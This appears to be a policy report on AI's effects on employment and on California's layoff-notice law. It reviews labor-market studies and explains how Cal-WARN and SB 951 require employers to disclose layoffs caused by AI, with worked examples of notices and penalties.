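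AI can't be the only thing slowing hiring. In Borovičková and Macaluso's *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), the chance of finding work fell most for people in occupations highly exposed to AI and for those with stable work histories. But their follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), attributes about half of the total decline since mid-2023 to workers in less exposed occupations. They conclude that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one.

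Two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, the latter co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, give a larger estimate of the jobs lost to slow hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their finding that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 700,000 fall is an observed change, but the 1.5 million estimate assumes that the old growth rate would have continued. The researchers name high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

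### Companies that use AI

An exposure score shows where AI could be useful, but not whether employers use it. Adoption studies try to address this limit by comparing workers or companies that use AI with those that don't.

In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) links the workers' answers to government records and finds no significant effect of AI on earnings or hours. Average time savings were only about 3%, which helps explain the result. The records make this much stronger evidence than an opinion survey. But the surveys predate the AI agents that now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the earnings of people already in work are weak evidence about people whom employers never hired.

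By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's US study of résumés and job postings, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that fewer people were entering junior roles.

Comparing companies that adopt AI with those that don't can also mislead. A fast-growing company may adopt AI earlier and also hire more people, which would make AI look good for jobs. Another company may stop hiring a year before its new system arrives. And if an adopter wins customers from a rival, the rival may cut jobs, so a comparison of the two would show employment rising at the company with AI even if the total fell.

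Usage data from AI companies, which the order lets EDD consult, can also help. Anthropic classifies Claude conversations as automating, where the user hands over a task, or collaborative, where the user works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10% lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of automating use. The association weakened with age. Collaborative use had no such association for young workers and was associated with slightly higher employment for those aged 41 to 49. This pattern is the best evidence that AI itself plays a part, since a general slump in office hiring should not depend on how people use a chatbot.

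These data cover only one company's product, and Claude itself classifies the conversations. A conversation also doesn't show whether the user is an employee, a student or a freelancer, or whether anyone's job changed as a result.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) also used Claude data but reached nearly the opposite result. The paper, from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found slower real wage growth in those exposed to AI, with no detectable effect on employment. Its data don't separate young workers, which could explain why it found no employment effect. The wage result is less convincing as evidence of AI's effect because the losses were concentrated among low-paid and service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and was likely to slow somewhat anyway.

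### When employers blame AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. The firm's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026. Employers attributed 142,393 of them, or 21%, to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). California employers announced 137,050 of the 692,510 cuts.

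Job cuts attributed to AI are a small part of ordinary job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers showed roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month of 2024 or 2025. The announced cuts counted by Challenger averaged about 63,000 a month in 2026, less than 4% of that number. Those attributed to AI averaged about 12,900, or 0.8%. The comparison is rough because Challenger counts planned cuts, mostly at employers large enough to make news, while the official figure covers actual layoffs at businesses of all sizes.

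AI's share of announced job cuts has risen sharply from about 5% in the same months of 2025, partly because other cuts fell. Government cuts alone dropped 92%. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level of 1.17 million, AI would have accounted for 12% of them in 2026. But the rise also reflects a real change in what employers announce, since the number of cuts attributed to AI grew 160%.

Monthly figures for job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to serve as a warning. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI, Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Some of the cuts will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

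Employers also have a reason to exaggerate AI's role. In a survey by the job-search site Resume.org, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders view it more favorably than financial trouble. The 59% figure can't be used to adjust Challenger's count, because it measures the share of managers who do this, not the number of jobs they cut, and a manager who emphasizes AI may be exaggerating a real cause.

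It is more useful to check whether the employer can describe the work that AI has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) attributes a similar standard to Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast, under which a company's plan must name the work AI changes. An employer that says only "We are becoming an AI-first company" has not described any such work. If it says that software now answers most billing questions, so 40 billing agents are leaving, an outsider could try to verify the claim.

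In a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9% credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the US workforce is roughly 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 job cuts that Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023. Neither number is a reliable count of jobs lost to AI. The survey result comes from fewer than 40 people, who may not know why their employer let them go, and Challenger's count leaves out companies that cut jobs without announcing it.

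### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

High interest rates and the technology industry's post-pandemic cuts make the payroll data harder to interpret, as they do the tracker's data. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Remote work, which spread through many of the same occupations, is another possible cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how much worse employment growth was for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026. The estimates use data from firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

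| Occupations compared on equal terms for | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in the table. The test is imperfect because its measure of interest-rate sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. But the gap also kept growing after rates peaked and began to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

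The post-pandemic correction explains more. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on unexposed ones by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the decline reversed that gain, and by November 2022 the two groups were roughly back to their 2018 and 2019 positions. A simple correction should have stopped there, so it doesn't explain the remaining 17 points.

Adjusting for education changes the result most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, which is then no longer clearly different from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. Or AI may be good at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed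 occupations.

The role of remote work is also still in dispute. AP's *Young and unemployed?* (2026) reported that a New York Fed study identified remote work as the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates, because it makes businesses more reluctant to hire inexperienced people. Fairlie and Wu likewise found some evidence of a link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026. In the payroll data, though, young workers also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

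It is reasonable to conclude that AI accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In the Dallas Fed's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) similarly concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for work it can do more efficiently than people.

### Who is affected

Young workers depend most on hiring, so a hiring slowdown affects them first. Older workers have mostly kept their jobs, but those who lose one can have a harder time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman Sachs found displaced workers aged 35 and over were affected most, with job searches about five weeks longer. A program aimed only at new graduates would not help these older workers.

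At every age, women work in occupations more exposed to AI than men do, and in the payroll data, employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men. Within the most exposed group, men are more likely than women to hold technical jobs such as software development. Public debate tends to focus on programmers, but office clerks and bookkeepers, many of them women, also have high exposure.

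College graduates are still underrepresented among people out of work for six months or more, but the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) shows their advantage shrinking. Workers without degrees are also at risk. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and this split reached workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates.

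### Which signals would move first

National totals would be among the last figures to show a disruption. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The job losses could be the start of something serious or one odd month, and the totals don't show whether AI contributed to them.

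Employers can stop advertising a job long before they dismiss anyone, so any effect of AI should appear early in job postings. Irwin and Brown reported that the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but barely changed in the wider economy. However, postings are becoming less reliable because AI makes it easy for companies to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

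Actual hiring of people in their early twenties is a better measure. The most informative comparison is between occupations where people delegate tasks to AI and occupations where they use it as an assistant. An ordinary downturn should affect hiring in both, so a widening gap between them would point to AI more clearly than a fall in either one.

Next, the damage would probably spread to older workers. Data on workers aged 26 to 30 already show a hint of this. In the sample of firms followed since 2021, their employment growth was 7 points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the sample that goes back to 2018, the gap was 5 points and could be due to chance. If the gap grows in both samples and reaches people in their thirties, employers merely avoiding beginners would no longer explain it.

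Separations would rise later, once employers could no longer shrink fast enough by leaving jobs unfilled. A rise only in occupations exposed to AI would mark the change from slow hiring to layoffs, and California's unemployment claims probably wouldn't rise until then. Job searches could lengthen sooner, since people who lose a job for any reason would be competing for fewer openings.

California could track hiring with the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators instead of building a new survey. The indicators draw on employers' payroll reports and count new hires by state, industry and age, but they come out months late and don't identify occupations. Even so, if hiring of workers under 25 fell in California's information and professional services industries, with no similar fall in construction or health care, that would be an earlier warning than a rise in unemployment claims.

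## Writing a layoff notice when AI is a cause

The state can learn of layoffs earlier from layoff notices than from unemployment claims, because employers have to send the notices before anyone leaves. But employers have not had to identify layoffs driven by AI in their 60-day Cal-WARN notices, as a California Assembly committee pointed out while considering SB 951.

SB 951 takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a large layoff, the notice will have to give the number of jobs affected, the work the technology will take over and the type of system involved.

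Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes wrote SB 951, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, seven weeks before LWDA's recommendations on Cal-WARN were due under directive 2. The governor's office presented the new workplace laws as building on the May order. Unlike the order, SB 951 places duties on private employers.

### Which layoffs need notice

Cal-WARN applies to a "covered establishment", which is an industrial or commercial facility, or part of one, that has had 75 or more employees, including part-time staff, at any time in the past 12 months. A site that has shrunk from 80 employees to 60 within the past year is therefore still covered.

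Three kinds of event require notice:

- A mass layoff, in which 50 or more employees at the site lose their positions within 30 days for lack of work or funds.
- A relocation, in which all or nearly all of the site's operations move 100 miles or more.
- A termination, which in this law means that the site stops all or most of its operations, not that the employer fires someone.

The number of workers affected matters only for a mass layoff. An employer closing a covered site must give notice even if just ten people still work there, according to the California Employment Development Department's employer guide, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*.

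Only people who have worked for the employer for at least six of the previous 12 months count as employees. The same guide applies this test to the 75-person threshold. Temporary layoffs can also count. California courts have treated a furlough (mandatory unpaid leave) of 50 or more workers within a month as a mass layoff, according to Class Law Group's *California WARN Act & Mass Layoff Laws*.

Under a separate rule, an employer that moves a call center abroad without giving notice can't receive state grants or state-guaranteed loans for five years, and can't claim a tax credit for five tax years. The rule doesn't cover handing the work to an AI system.

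The exemptions are narrow. Employers in film, broadcasting, construction, logging, drilling and mining don't have to give notice when a project ends if they hired people only for that project. Employers also don't have to notify seasonal workers who knew their jobs were temporary. A physical calamity or act of war also excuses the employer.

The Department of Industrial Relations can also excuse a company from giving notice of a closure or relocation if the company was trying to raise capital or win business to save the site and the notice would have ruined its chances. This exemption doesn't cover mass layoffs, as the older text of the law on Justia also shows. None of the exemptions is likely to help an employer that lays off office staff because it has installed an AI system.

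### How the federal rules differ

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act also requires 60 days' notice, but it covers fewer layoffs. The table gives the main differences.

| | Federal act | Cal-WARN |
|---|---|---|
| Size of employer | 100 or more full-time employees | 75 or more full-time and part-time employees at the site |
| Layoffs within 30 days | 50 to 499 full-time employees, if they make up at least 33% of the site's full-time workforce; or 500 or more | 50 or more employees, whatever their share of the workforce |
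| Closures | 50 or more employees | Any number |
| Moves of 100 miles or more | No separate rule | Any number |
| Unforeseeable business circumstances | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Local recipients | Chief elected official of the local government | Local workforce board, and chief elected official of each city and county |

The federal act's 33% test matters most for AI layoffs because an AI system may replace much of one department while leaving the rest of a large site unchanged. At a site with 400 full-time employees, the federal act would not apply until the employer laid off 132 of them, while Cal-WARN would apply at 50.

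California's law is stricter in a sudden downturn because it has no exemption for unforeseeable circumstances. Newsom relaxed the notice rules by emergency order during the pandemic, from March 4, 2020, to July 1, 2021. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) suggests future governors could issue similar orders in another emergency, but an employer can't count on such an order for a layoff it has planned around new software.

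### Who gets the notice and what it contains

The employer must send written notice to the affected employees, EDD, the local workforce board, and the chief elected official of each city and county where the layoff happens. EDD's guide says they must all receive it at least 60 days before the layoff, so mailing it on the 60th day is too late. Employees can get the notice by first-class mail, by hand, or in their pay envelope, but a preprinted slip routinely included with paychecks doesn't count. EDD takes its copy by email.

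Much of the content comes from the federal act, because California's law requires the same elements even when the federal act doesn't apply. The notice must identify the site and a company contact. It must state whether the layoffs are permanent and whether the whole site is closing, when people will leave, and how many will go from each job title. If the workers have a union, the notice must name it. The notice must also state whether workers have "bumping rights", which let a senior employee whose job is ending take a junior colleague's job.

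SB 617, which Newsom signed on October 1, 2025, added more from January 1, 2026. Heller and Wilger, in *California Expands State WARN Act Obligations*, list the additions:

- whether the employer plans to coordinate services for the workers through the local workforce board, through another organization, or not at all;
- a working email address and phone number for the board, with a set description of its services;
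- a description of CalFresh, the state's food assistance program, with its helpline and a link to its website;
- a working email address and phone number for the employer.

If the employer chooses to coordinate services, it must arrange them within 30 days of the notice date. The services might include an orientation session where board staff explain unemployment benefits, job-search help and training.

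EDD's guide for employers slightly overstates the requirement when it says notices "must explain how you will support workers who are laid off". An employer can comply by writing that it doesn't plan to coordinate any services. The guide also paraphrases the description of the board's services, but SB 617 prescribes exact wording, so employers would be safer copying the text from the law.

Heller and Wilger also note that SB 617 doesn't specify whether every recipient's notice needs the new wording. Some of it is of little use to certain recipients, such as the workforce board's phone number in the board's own copy. They recommend including everything in every copy. That advice still makes sense because SB 951 repeats the SB 617 provisions without settling the point.

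They also suggest that an employer could write that it has no current plans to coordinate services if it doesn't want to tell the board about a layoff in advance, then work with the board after sending the notice. Workers may therefore still get help when the employer answers "no" on the form, and the board contacts the employer anyway after EDD has processed the notice.

### The penalties for late notice

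An employer that gives late notice or none owes each affected worker back pay for every day of notice missed, up to 60 days. Section 1402 of the Labor Code, reprinted in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), sets the rate at the worker's final pay or average pay over the last three years, whichever is higher. The employer also owes the value of lost benefits, including medical expenses the worker's health plan would have covered.

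Liability also can't exceed half the number of days the person worked for the employer. This limit should almost never matter, because a worker needs six months in the job to qualify for notice, and half of that is about 90 days, well above the 60-day cap.

The employer can subtract both the wages it paid for the period of missing notice and any payments it had no legal obligation to make, according to CalChamber's *Penalties for violating the WARN Act*.

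An employer that fails to notify EDD, the board or local officials faces a separate civil penalty of up to $500 a day. Under section 1403 in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the employer can avoid this penalty by paying the workers everything it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. Seyfarth notes that the penalty may also be lower if the employer can prove it acted in good faith.

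Workers, their representatives and local governments can sue, and a court can make the employer pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. The state's Labor Commissioner can also investigate and order temporary relief.

### What SB 951 adds

SB 951 keeps all of these thresholds, deadlines and penalties, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms. SB 951 requires employers to add information to notices they already have to send. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951*, the requirement applies when AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions" causes the layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part".

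The employer must then disclose three things:

- the number of layoffs substantially due to the technology, with the occupations and work locations;
- the job functions of the replaced workers that the technology will automate;
- the specific category or type of AI system or other technology.

The notice must also include the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. The employer doesn't have to name the product or its maker, or state how much money it expects to save.

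The law's final text is more reliable than the summary GovBuddy prints above it, which describes an abandoned draft. That draft would have required 90 days' notice and given workers a right to bid on other jobs with the employer.

Whether a technology counts as AI should rarely matter, because the law also covers "other automated technology". A warehouse that replaces 60 packers with conventional robots would have to make the same disclosures as an office that replaces 60 clerks with a language model.

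"Substantial part" is harder to apply because SB 951 doesn't define it. Suppose a company lays off 60 people, 25 because of a new AI system and 35 because it lost a customer. AI accounts for about 42% of the layoffs, which most people would call substantial, so the company should use the heading and report the 25. If AI accounted for only three of the 60, the company could reasonably leave it out. A court or the Labor Commissioner may eventually have to decide where the threshold falls between those two cases.

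The phrase "replacing or automating employment positions" is also open to dispute. If software answers customers in place of 60 agents, it has clearly replaced them. But suppose an AI assistant helps 200 agents work faster, so that the company needs only 140. The company could argue that the assistant didn't automate anyone's position. The 60 people who lost their jobs could reply that it replaced their labor. The workers seem to have the better argument, since the company needs fewer positions because of the technology, but the text doesn't settle the question.

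A company that cuts its marketing staff to pay for data centers would probably fall outside the law, even if it mentioned AI when announcing the cuts, because AI would not be doing the marketing.

The bill doesn't set a specific penalty for leaving out the AI information. The back-pay and civil-penalty sections refer to the part of Cal-WARN that lists who must receive notice, but the AI disclosures are in a different part. An employer that sent an otherwise complete notice on time could argue that it owes nothing for the omission. A court might disagree and hold that a notice missing required contents is invalid. The Labor Commissioner could also investigate. Employers that leave out the SB 617 information could likewise argue that they owe nothing for the omission.

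EDD has to publish a summary of the AI notices on its website as part of its regular Cal-WARN reporting, and post statewide totals every quarter. SB 951 doesn't specify how detailed the summaries should be or whether they should name employers.

### When the new rules start

In the Newsweek article *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) reported that SB 951 would not take effect until July 2027. That date is almost certainly wrong. Most California bills take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, unless they are urgent or set their own date. The final text of SB 951 sets no other date for the notice rules.

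The California Legislature's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), a fiscal analysis for a May Senate hearing, listed the bill as non-urgent with an effective date of January 1, 2027. Legislators then rewrote the bill without adding a later start date.

Giella may have confused it with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Newsom signed both bills on the same day, and SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

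EDD may not be fully ready in January, but employers have to include the new information either way. EDD told the Senate that changes to its computer systems could make the date "operationally infeasible", and estimated that they would cost $1.8 million initially and at least $400,000 a year after that. It was describing a broader draft, which would also have required employers to notify EDD when they stopped hiring because of AI, so the final version should take less work.

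SB 951 has no rule for layoffs already under way on January 1, 2027. Heller and Wilger read SB 617 as applying to notices issued on or after its start date, and the same approach would make sense for SB 951. A notice sent on December 30, 2026, for a layoff on March 1, 2027, would then not need the AI information. Employers planning AI layoffs for early 2027 could therefore avoid disclosing it by sending their notices before the new year.

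### A notice for 60 support staff

Suppose a company has 400 full-time employees at a site in California. It installs an AI system that answers customers by chat and email, and plans to lay off 60 customer-support representatives on June 1, 2027. All 60 have worked there for more than a year, and they have no union.

The site has more than 75 employees and the layoff involves more than 50, so Cal-WARN applies. The federal act doesn't, because 60 people are only 15% of the workforce. Everyone entitled to notice must receive it by Friday, April 2, which is 60 calendar days before June 1.

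The notice could contain the following:

| Item | What the company would write | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "This notice is for a technology displacement" | SB 951 |
| Employer and site | Name and address of the site; name, phone number and email address of a company contact | Federal elements and SB 617 |
| Type of action | Permanent layoffs; the site will stay open | Federal elements |
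| Timing | All 60 employees will leave on June 1, 2027 | Federal elements |
| Jobs affected | 60 customer support representatives | Federal elements |
| Bumping rights | None | Federal elements |
| Layoffs due to technology | All 60, all customer support representatives at this site | SB 951 |
| Functions to be automated | Answering billing and delivery questions, issuing routine refunds, and passing complex complaints to specialists | SB 951 |
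| Type of technology | A generative AI system that replies to customers by chat and email | SB 951 |
| Services for workers | The company will coordinate an orientation through the local workforce board; the board's email address and phone number; the required description of its services | SB 617 |
| Food assistance | A description of CalFresh, its helpline and a link to its website | SB 617 |

Because the company has promised an orientation, it must arrange one by May 2 if it dates the notice April 2.

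The entry on job functions will be the most informative part if the company fills it in carefully. The workforce board would learn very little from "customer support tasks." From the entry in the table, the board could infer that the company still needs people for complex complaints, and look for similar work elsewhere for those laid off.

### What 20 days' notice would cost

Now suppose the company doesn't deliver any of the notices until May 12, which is 20 days before the layoffs. The notice is 40 days short. CalChamber uses the same figures in its guide, which appears to describe the federal act, where 20 days' notice leaves 40 days of liability.

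The notice period runs in calendar days, but it is less clear whether 40 days of missing notice means 40 days of pay or pay only for the workdays in that period. Someone who works five days a week would have worked about 29 days (40 × 5 ÷ 7). A cautious company would calculate both figures.

Assume each representative earns $240 a day and has benefits worth another $60 for each day worked:

| How back pay is counted | Per worker | For all 60 |
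|---|---|---|
| Working days (29 × $300) | $8,700 | $522,000 |
| Calendar days (40 × $300) | $12,000 | $720,000 |

The working-day figure is closer to what people would have earned if they had received full notice. The total could be higher because the company would also owe any medical expenses that its health plan would have covered.

The late notice to EDD, the board and local officials could add a civil penalty of up to $20,000 (40 × $500). If the company ordered the layoffs on May 12, it could avoid this penalty by paying the workers in full by June 2. The penalty is small compared with the back pay, so it gives a company little extra reason to send its notices on time.

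Giving short notice saves the company little if it pays what it owes. With full notice from May 12, the representatives would have stayed on the payroll until July 11. If the company lets them go on June 1, it owes roughly the same wages for the remaining 40 days and gets no work in return. It gains only if some workers never claim their back pay. If it wants them to stop work immediately, it can send them home on May 12 and keep paying them until July 11.

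### Why 45 layoffs would need no notice

If the same company laid off 45 support representatives instead of 60, it would not have to notify anyone under Cal-WARN. This would be true even if AI replaced all 45, because SB 951 only adds information to notices the employer already has to give. The 40 customer-service agents in the earlier example would also fall below the threshold.

The count includes layoffs for any reason. If the company also laid off five accountants for budget reasons in the same 30 days, the total would reach 50, and the company would have to give notice to all 50 workers. The notice would carry the technology heading and list the 45 support jobs as replaced by AI.

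Timing can also change the result. If 45 people left on June 1 and another 15 on June 20, all 60 would count as one mass layoff. If the second group left in mid-July instead, no 30-day period would include 50 layoffs, so the company would not have to send a notice for either group.

The number can also fall below 50 because recent hires don't count. Suppose 11 of the 60 representatives in the original example had joined after early October 2026. They would have worked there for less than six months by April 2, so only 49 employees would count and the company would not need to give notice. This could happen fairly easily in a support team with high turnover.

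The 50-person minimum wouldn't apply if the company were closing the site. Suppose a separate support center had 80 employees last fall and has 45 now. If the company closes it because AI can do the work, it has to give notice, including the AI disclosures, to each of the 45 who qualifies as an employee.

### The report on hiring

Employers that reduce their workforce by not hiring don't have to give notice either. SB 951 instead requires EDD to report to the Legislature by January 1, 2028, on how AI affects business hiring, including its impact on industries and occupations statewide and in each region.

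For this report, the bill introduces the term "technological cessation in hiring", which means permanently ending hiring or contracting for a particular occupation or position, at least partly because of the employer's use of AI or other automation. A company that permanently stopped hiring junior programmers partly because of AI would fit the definition even if it kept all its current ones and hired enough salespeople to keep its total workforce the same size.

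EDD has to include at least one of four things in the report:

- recommendations on whether and how employers should give public notice when they stop hiring for this reason;
- trends in hiring across industries or occupations with different levels of AI exposure;
- a summary of how businesses use AI and how it affects their hiring;
- a summary of existing research.

EDD has to include only one of the options, so it could choose the research summary and make no recommendation on public notice. It would still have to discuss the effects on industries and occupations. The third option would be more useful, and EDD could draw on the business feedback it gathers under directive 6.

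The word "permanently" could cause trouble if legislators later base a notice requirement on the definition. Employers often describe a hiring freeze as temporary, and may not know whether they will ever recruit for a position again. A rule based on time, such as no hiring for a position for 12 months, would be easier to check.

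## Designing notices that give early warning

In Directive 2, Newsom asked LWDA how Cal-WARN could give the state early warning data. The Legislature was already working on an answer, SB 951, when he signed the order. It amended the bill eight times between March and August 2026, and the drafts show which ideas legislators tried and dropped.

Under the final law, California will learn more about large layoffs that employers attribute to AI. New York's experience suggests there may be few of these. New York has asked about automation in its layoff notices since March 2025, and in the first year none of more than 160 companies answered yes.

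### How SB 951 shrank

Reyes introduced the bill on February 2 as a separate law, the California Worker Technological Displacement Act. It covered public agencies and employers of any size and counted independent contractors as workers. People losing their jobs to AI at employers with more than 100 workers could have bid first on the employer's other positions. The table follows the drafts in CalMatters' online record of the bill.

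| Draft | Size of layoff | Days' notice | AI's role | Technology to disclose | First bid | Notice when hiring stops | Estimated cost to EDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 90 | Whole or substantial cause | System, maker and reason for using it | Yes | Yes, and when hiring falls | – |
| March 26 to April 22 | Same | 90 | Whole or primary cause | Same | Yes | Yes | – |
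| May 14 | 25 workers | 60 | Whole cause | Type, maker and reason | Yes | Yes | $1.8 million once, then at least $400,000 a year |
| June 22 | 50 workers | 60 | Whole cause | Type and maker | Yes | Yes | – |
| July 2 and August 13 | 50 employees | 60 | Whole or substantial cause | Type and maker | No | Yes | $10,000 once, then $100,000 a year |
| August 21 (final) | 50 employees | 60 | Whole or substantial cause | Type | No | No, but EDD must report on hiring | No separate estimate |

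The first cost estimate comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee and the second from the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Neither committee explained the drop, but a likely reason is that legislators moved the layoff disclosures into Cal-WARN on July 2, so EDD could add them to notices it already handles. Analyses of the final version repeated the August figures, even though legislators had replaced the hiring notice with a report by then.

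The Senate passed the May version 28–9, the day before Newsom signed the order. The Assembly passed the final one 56–15 on August 31.

### What unions and employers argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which Gonzalez leads, sponsored SB 951. It argued that the state needs reliable local data before it can respond to AI job losses, and called the bill a "small, but crucial first step". Advance notice would also give workers and their communities time to prepare. The federation added that employers adopt AI even when its abilities are exaggerated, which leaves the remaining staff with more work.

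The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. In the Assembly privacy committee's July 1 analysis, the coalition argued that legislators should wait for the review Newsom had ordered. It was reasonable to want the review first, but waiting would have meant a serious delay. LWDA's recommendations were due on November 17, after the session ended, so an ordinary bill based on them would probably not have taken effect until January 2028.

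In August the coalition argued that the tracker already collects most of the same information. The overlap is only partial, because the tracker doesn't count people until they file claims, and it can't show why they lost their jobs or what software now does their work.

The coalition also warned of lawsuits, citing a study that found $824 million in settlements in 2022–2023 in cases where layoff notices overlapped with claims under the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue over labor violations on the state's behalf. This is weak evidence against SB 951. Companies that lay off many people may face more claims from former employees whatever their notices contain, and the final law doesn't increase the number of layoffs that need notice.

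### How large a layoff should count

Under the February draft, a shop with 12 workers would have had to give notice before replacing three of them with AI. The Chamber objected even to the later threshold of 25, because Cal-WARN starts at 50. Legislators raised the threshold to 50 in June. In July they limited the layoff notice to employers already under Cal-WARN, which left out public agencies and independent contractors.

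The final threshold spares small companies the work of filing notices but leaves a large gap in the data. If 20 accounting firms, each with 40 employees, replaced five bookkeepers apiece, 100 people would lose their jobs and no firm would have to file a notice.

Legislators could close some of this gap without extending the full 60-day duty to small firms. They could have employers report smaller layoffs to EDD afterward on a short form, with no risk of back pay. This would give the state the data at much lower cost to employers, but it wouldn't give workers the notice they need before a layoff.

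The period for counting layoffs matters too. The February draft counted positions eliminated over 12 months, so an employer couldn't have avoided notice by dismissing people in small groups. The May draft switched to 30 days, which matches Cal-WARN but lets an employer avoid notice by spreading out its cuts. Under the federal act, separate layoffs within 90 days can be added together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes.

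### How early the notice should come

The author cut the notice period from 90 days to 60 in May to match Cal-WARN. Newsom had vetoed a 2023 bill that would have required 90 days' notice for all mass layoffs, according to the Assembly labor committee's analysis.

A longer notice period for AI layoffs alone would also have given employers a reason to blame something else, because they decide whether AI caused a layoff. Any extra duty tied to that answer has the same problem, including the right of first bid. Dropping both left workers with less protection, but it probably made employers more likely to answer honestly.

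Sixty days is enough time to arrange an orientation or start a job search, but rarely enough to learn a new occupation. The notice also comes late in the employer's planning. A company that replaces its support staff with software has usually chosen and tested the software before it sends the notices.

Still, notices arrive well before unemployment data. In the earlier example of 60 support representatives, the company would notify EDD by April 2, 2027, of layoffs on June 1. The tracker's figures for June would normally come out in mid-July, more than three months after the notice.

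EDD could lose most of that lead by publishing too slowly. The quarterly total for April through June can't come out until after the representatives have left. If EDD posts a summary of each AI notice when the notice arrives, the public will get the warning in time.

### How much of the cause must be AI

The February draft covered layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI. The May draft narrowed this to layoffs caused "in whole" by AI, and the July draft restored the original wording.

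The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business group, helped bring about the broader rule by complaining that "caused in whole" was nearly impossible to establish, because companies cut jobs for several overlapping reasons. The Assembly privacy committee agreed that hardly any layoff would be due solely to AI, and it widened the standard instead of dropping the requirement.

The new wording makes the duty harder to avoid, but employers still make the first judgment about whether it applies. Many well-known cases would be open to argument. Oracle's layoff of 30,000 people in March, which, according to the committee's analysis, helped pay for AI infrastructure, probably wouldn't count. Jack Dorsey of Block tied a 40% staff cut to "intelligence tools" and smaller teams, which comes much closer to counting, but his announcement didn't identify the work the tools had taken over.

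### New York's checkbox

New York asks a looser question than any draft of SB 951 did. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labor department to collect more data from employers filing layoff notices. Since March 2025, the online form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the question as mandatory. An employer that answers yes then specifies AI or another technology on a second screen, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI*.

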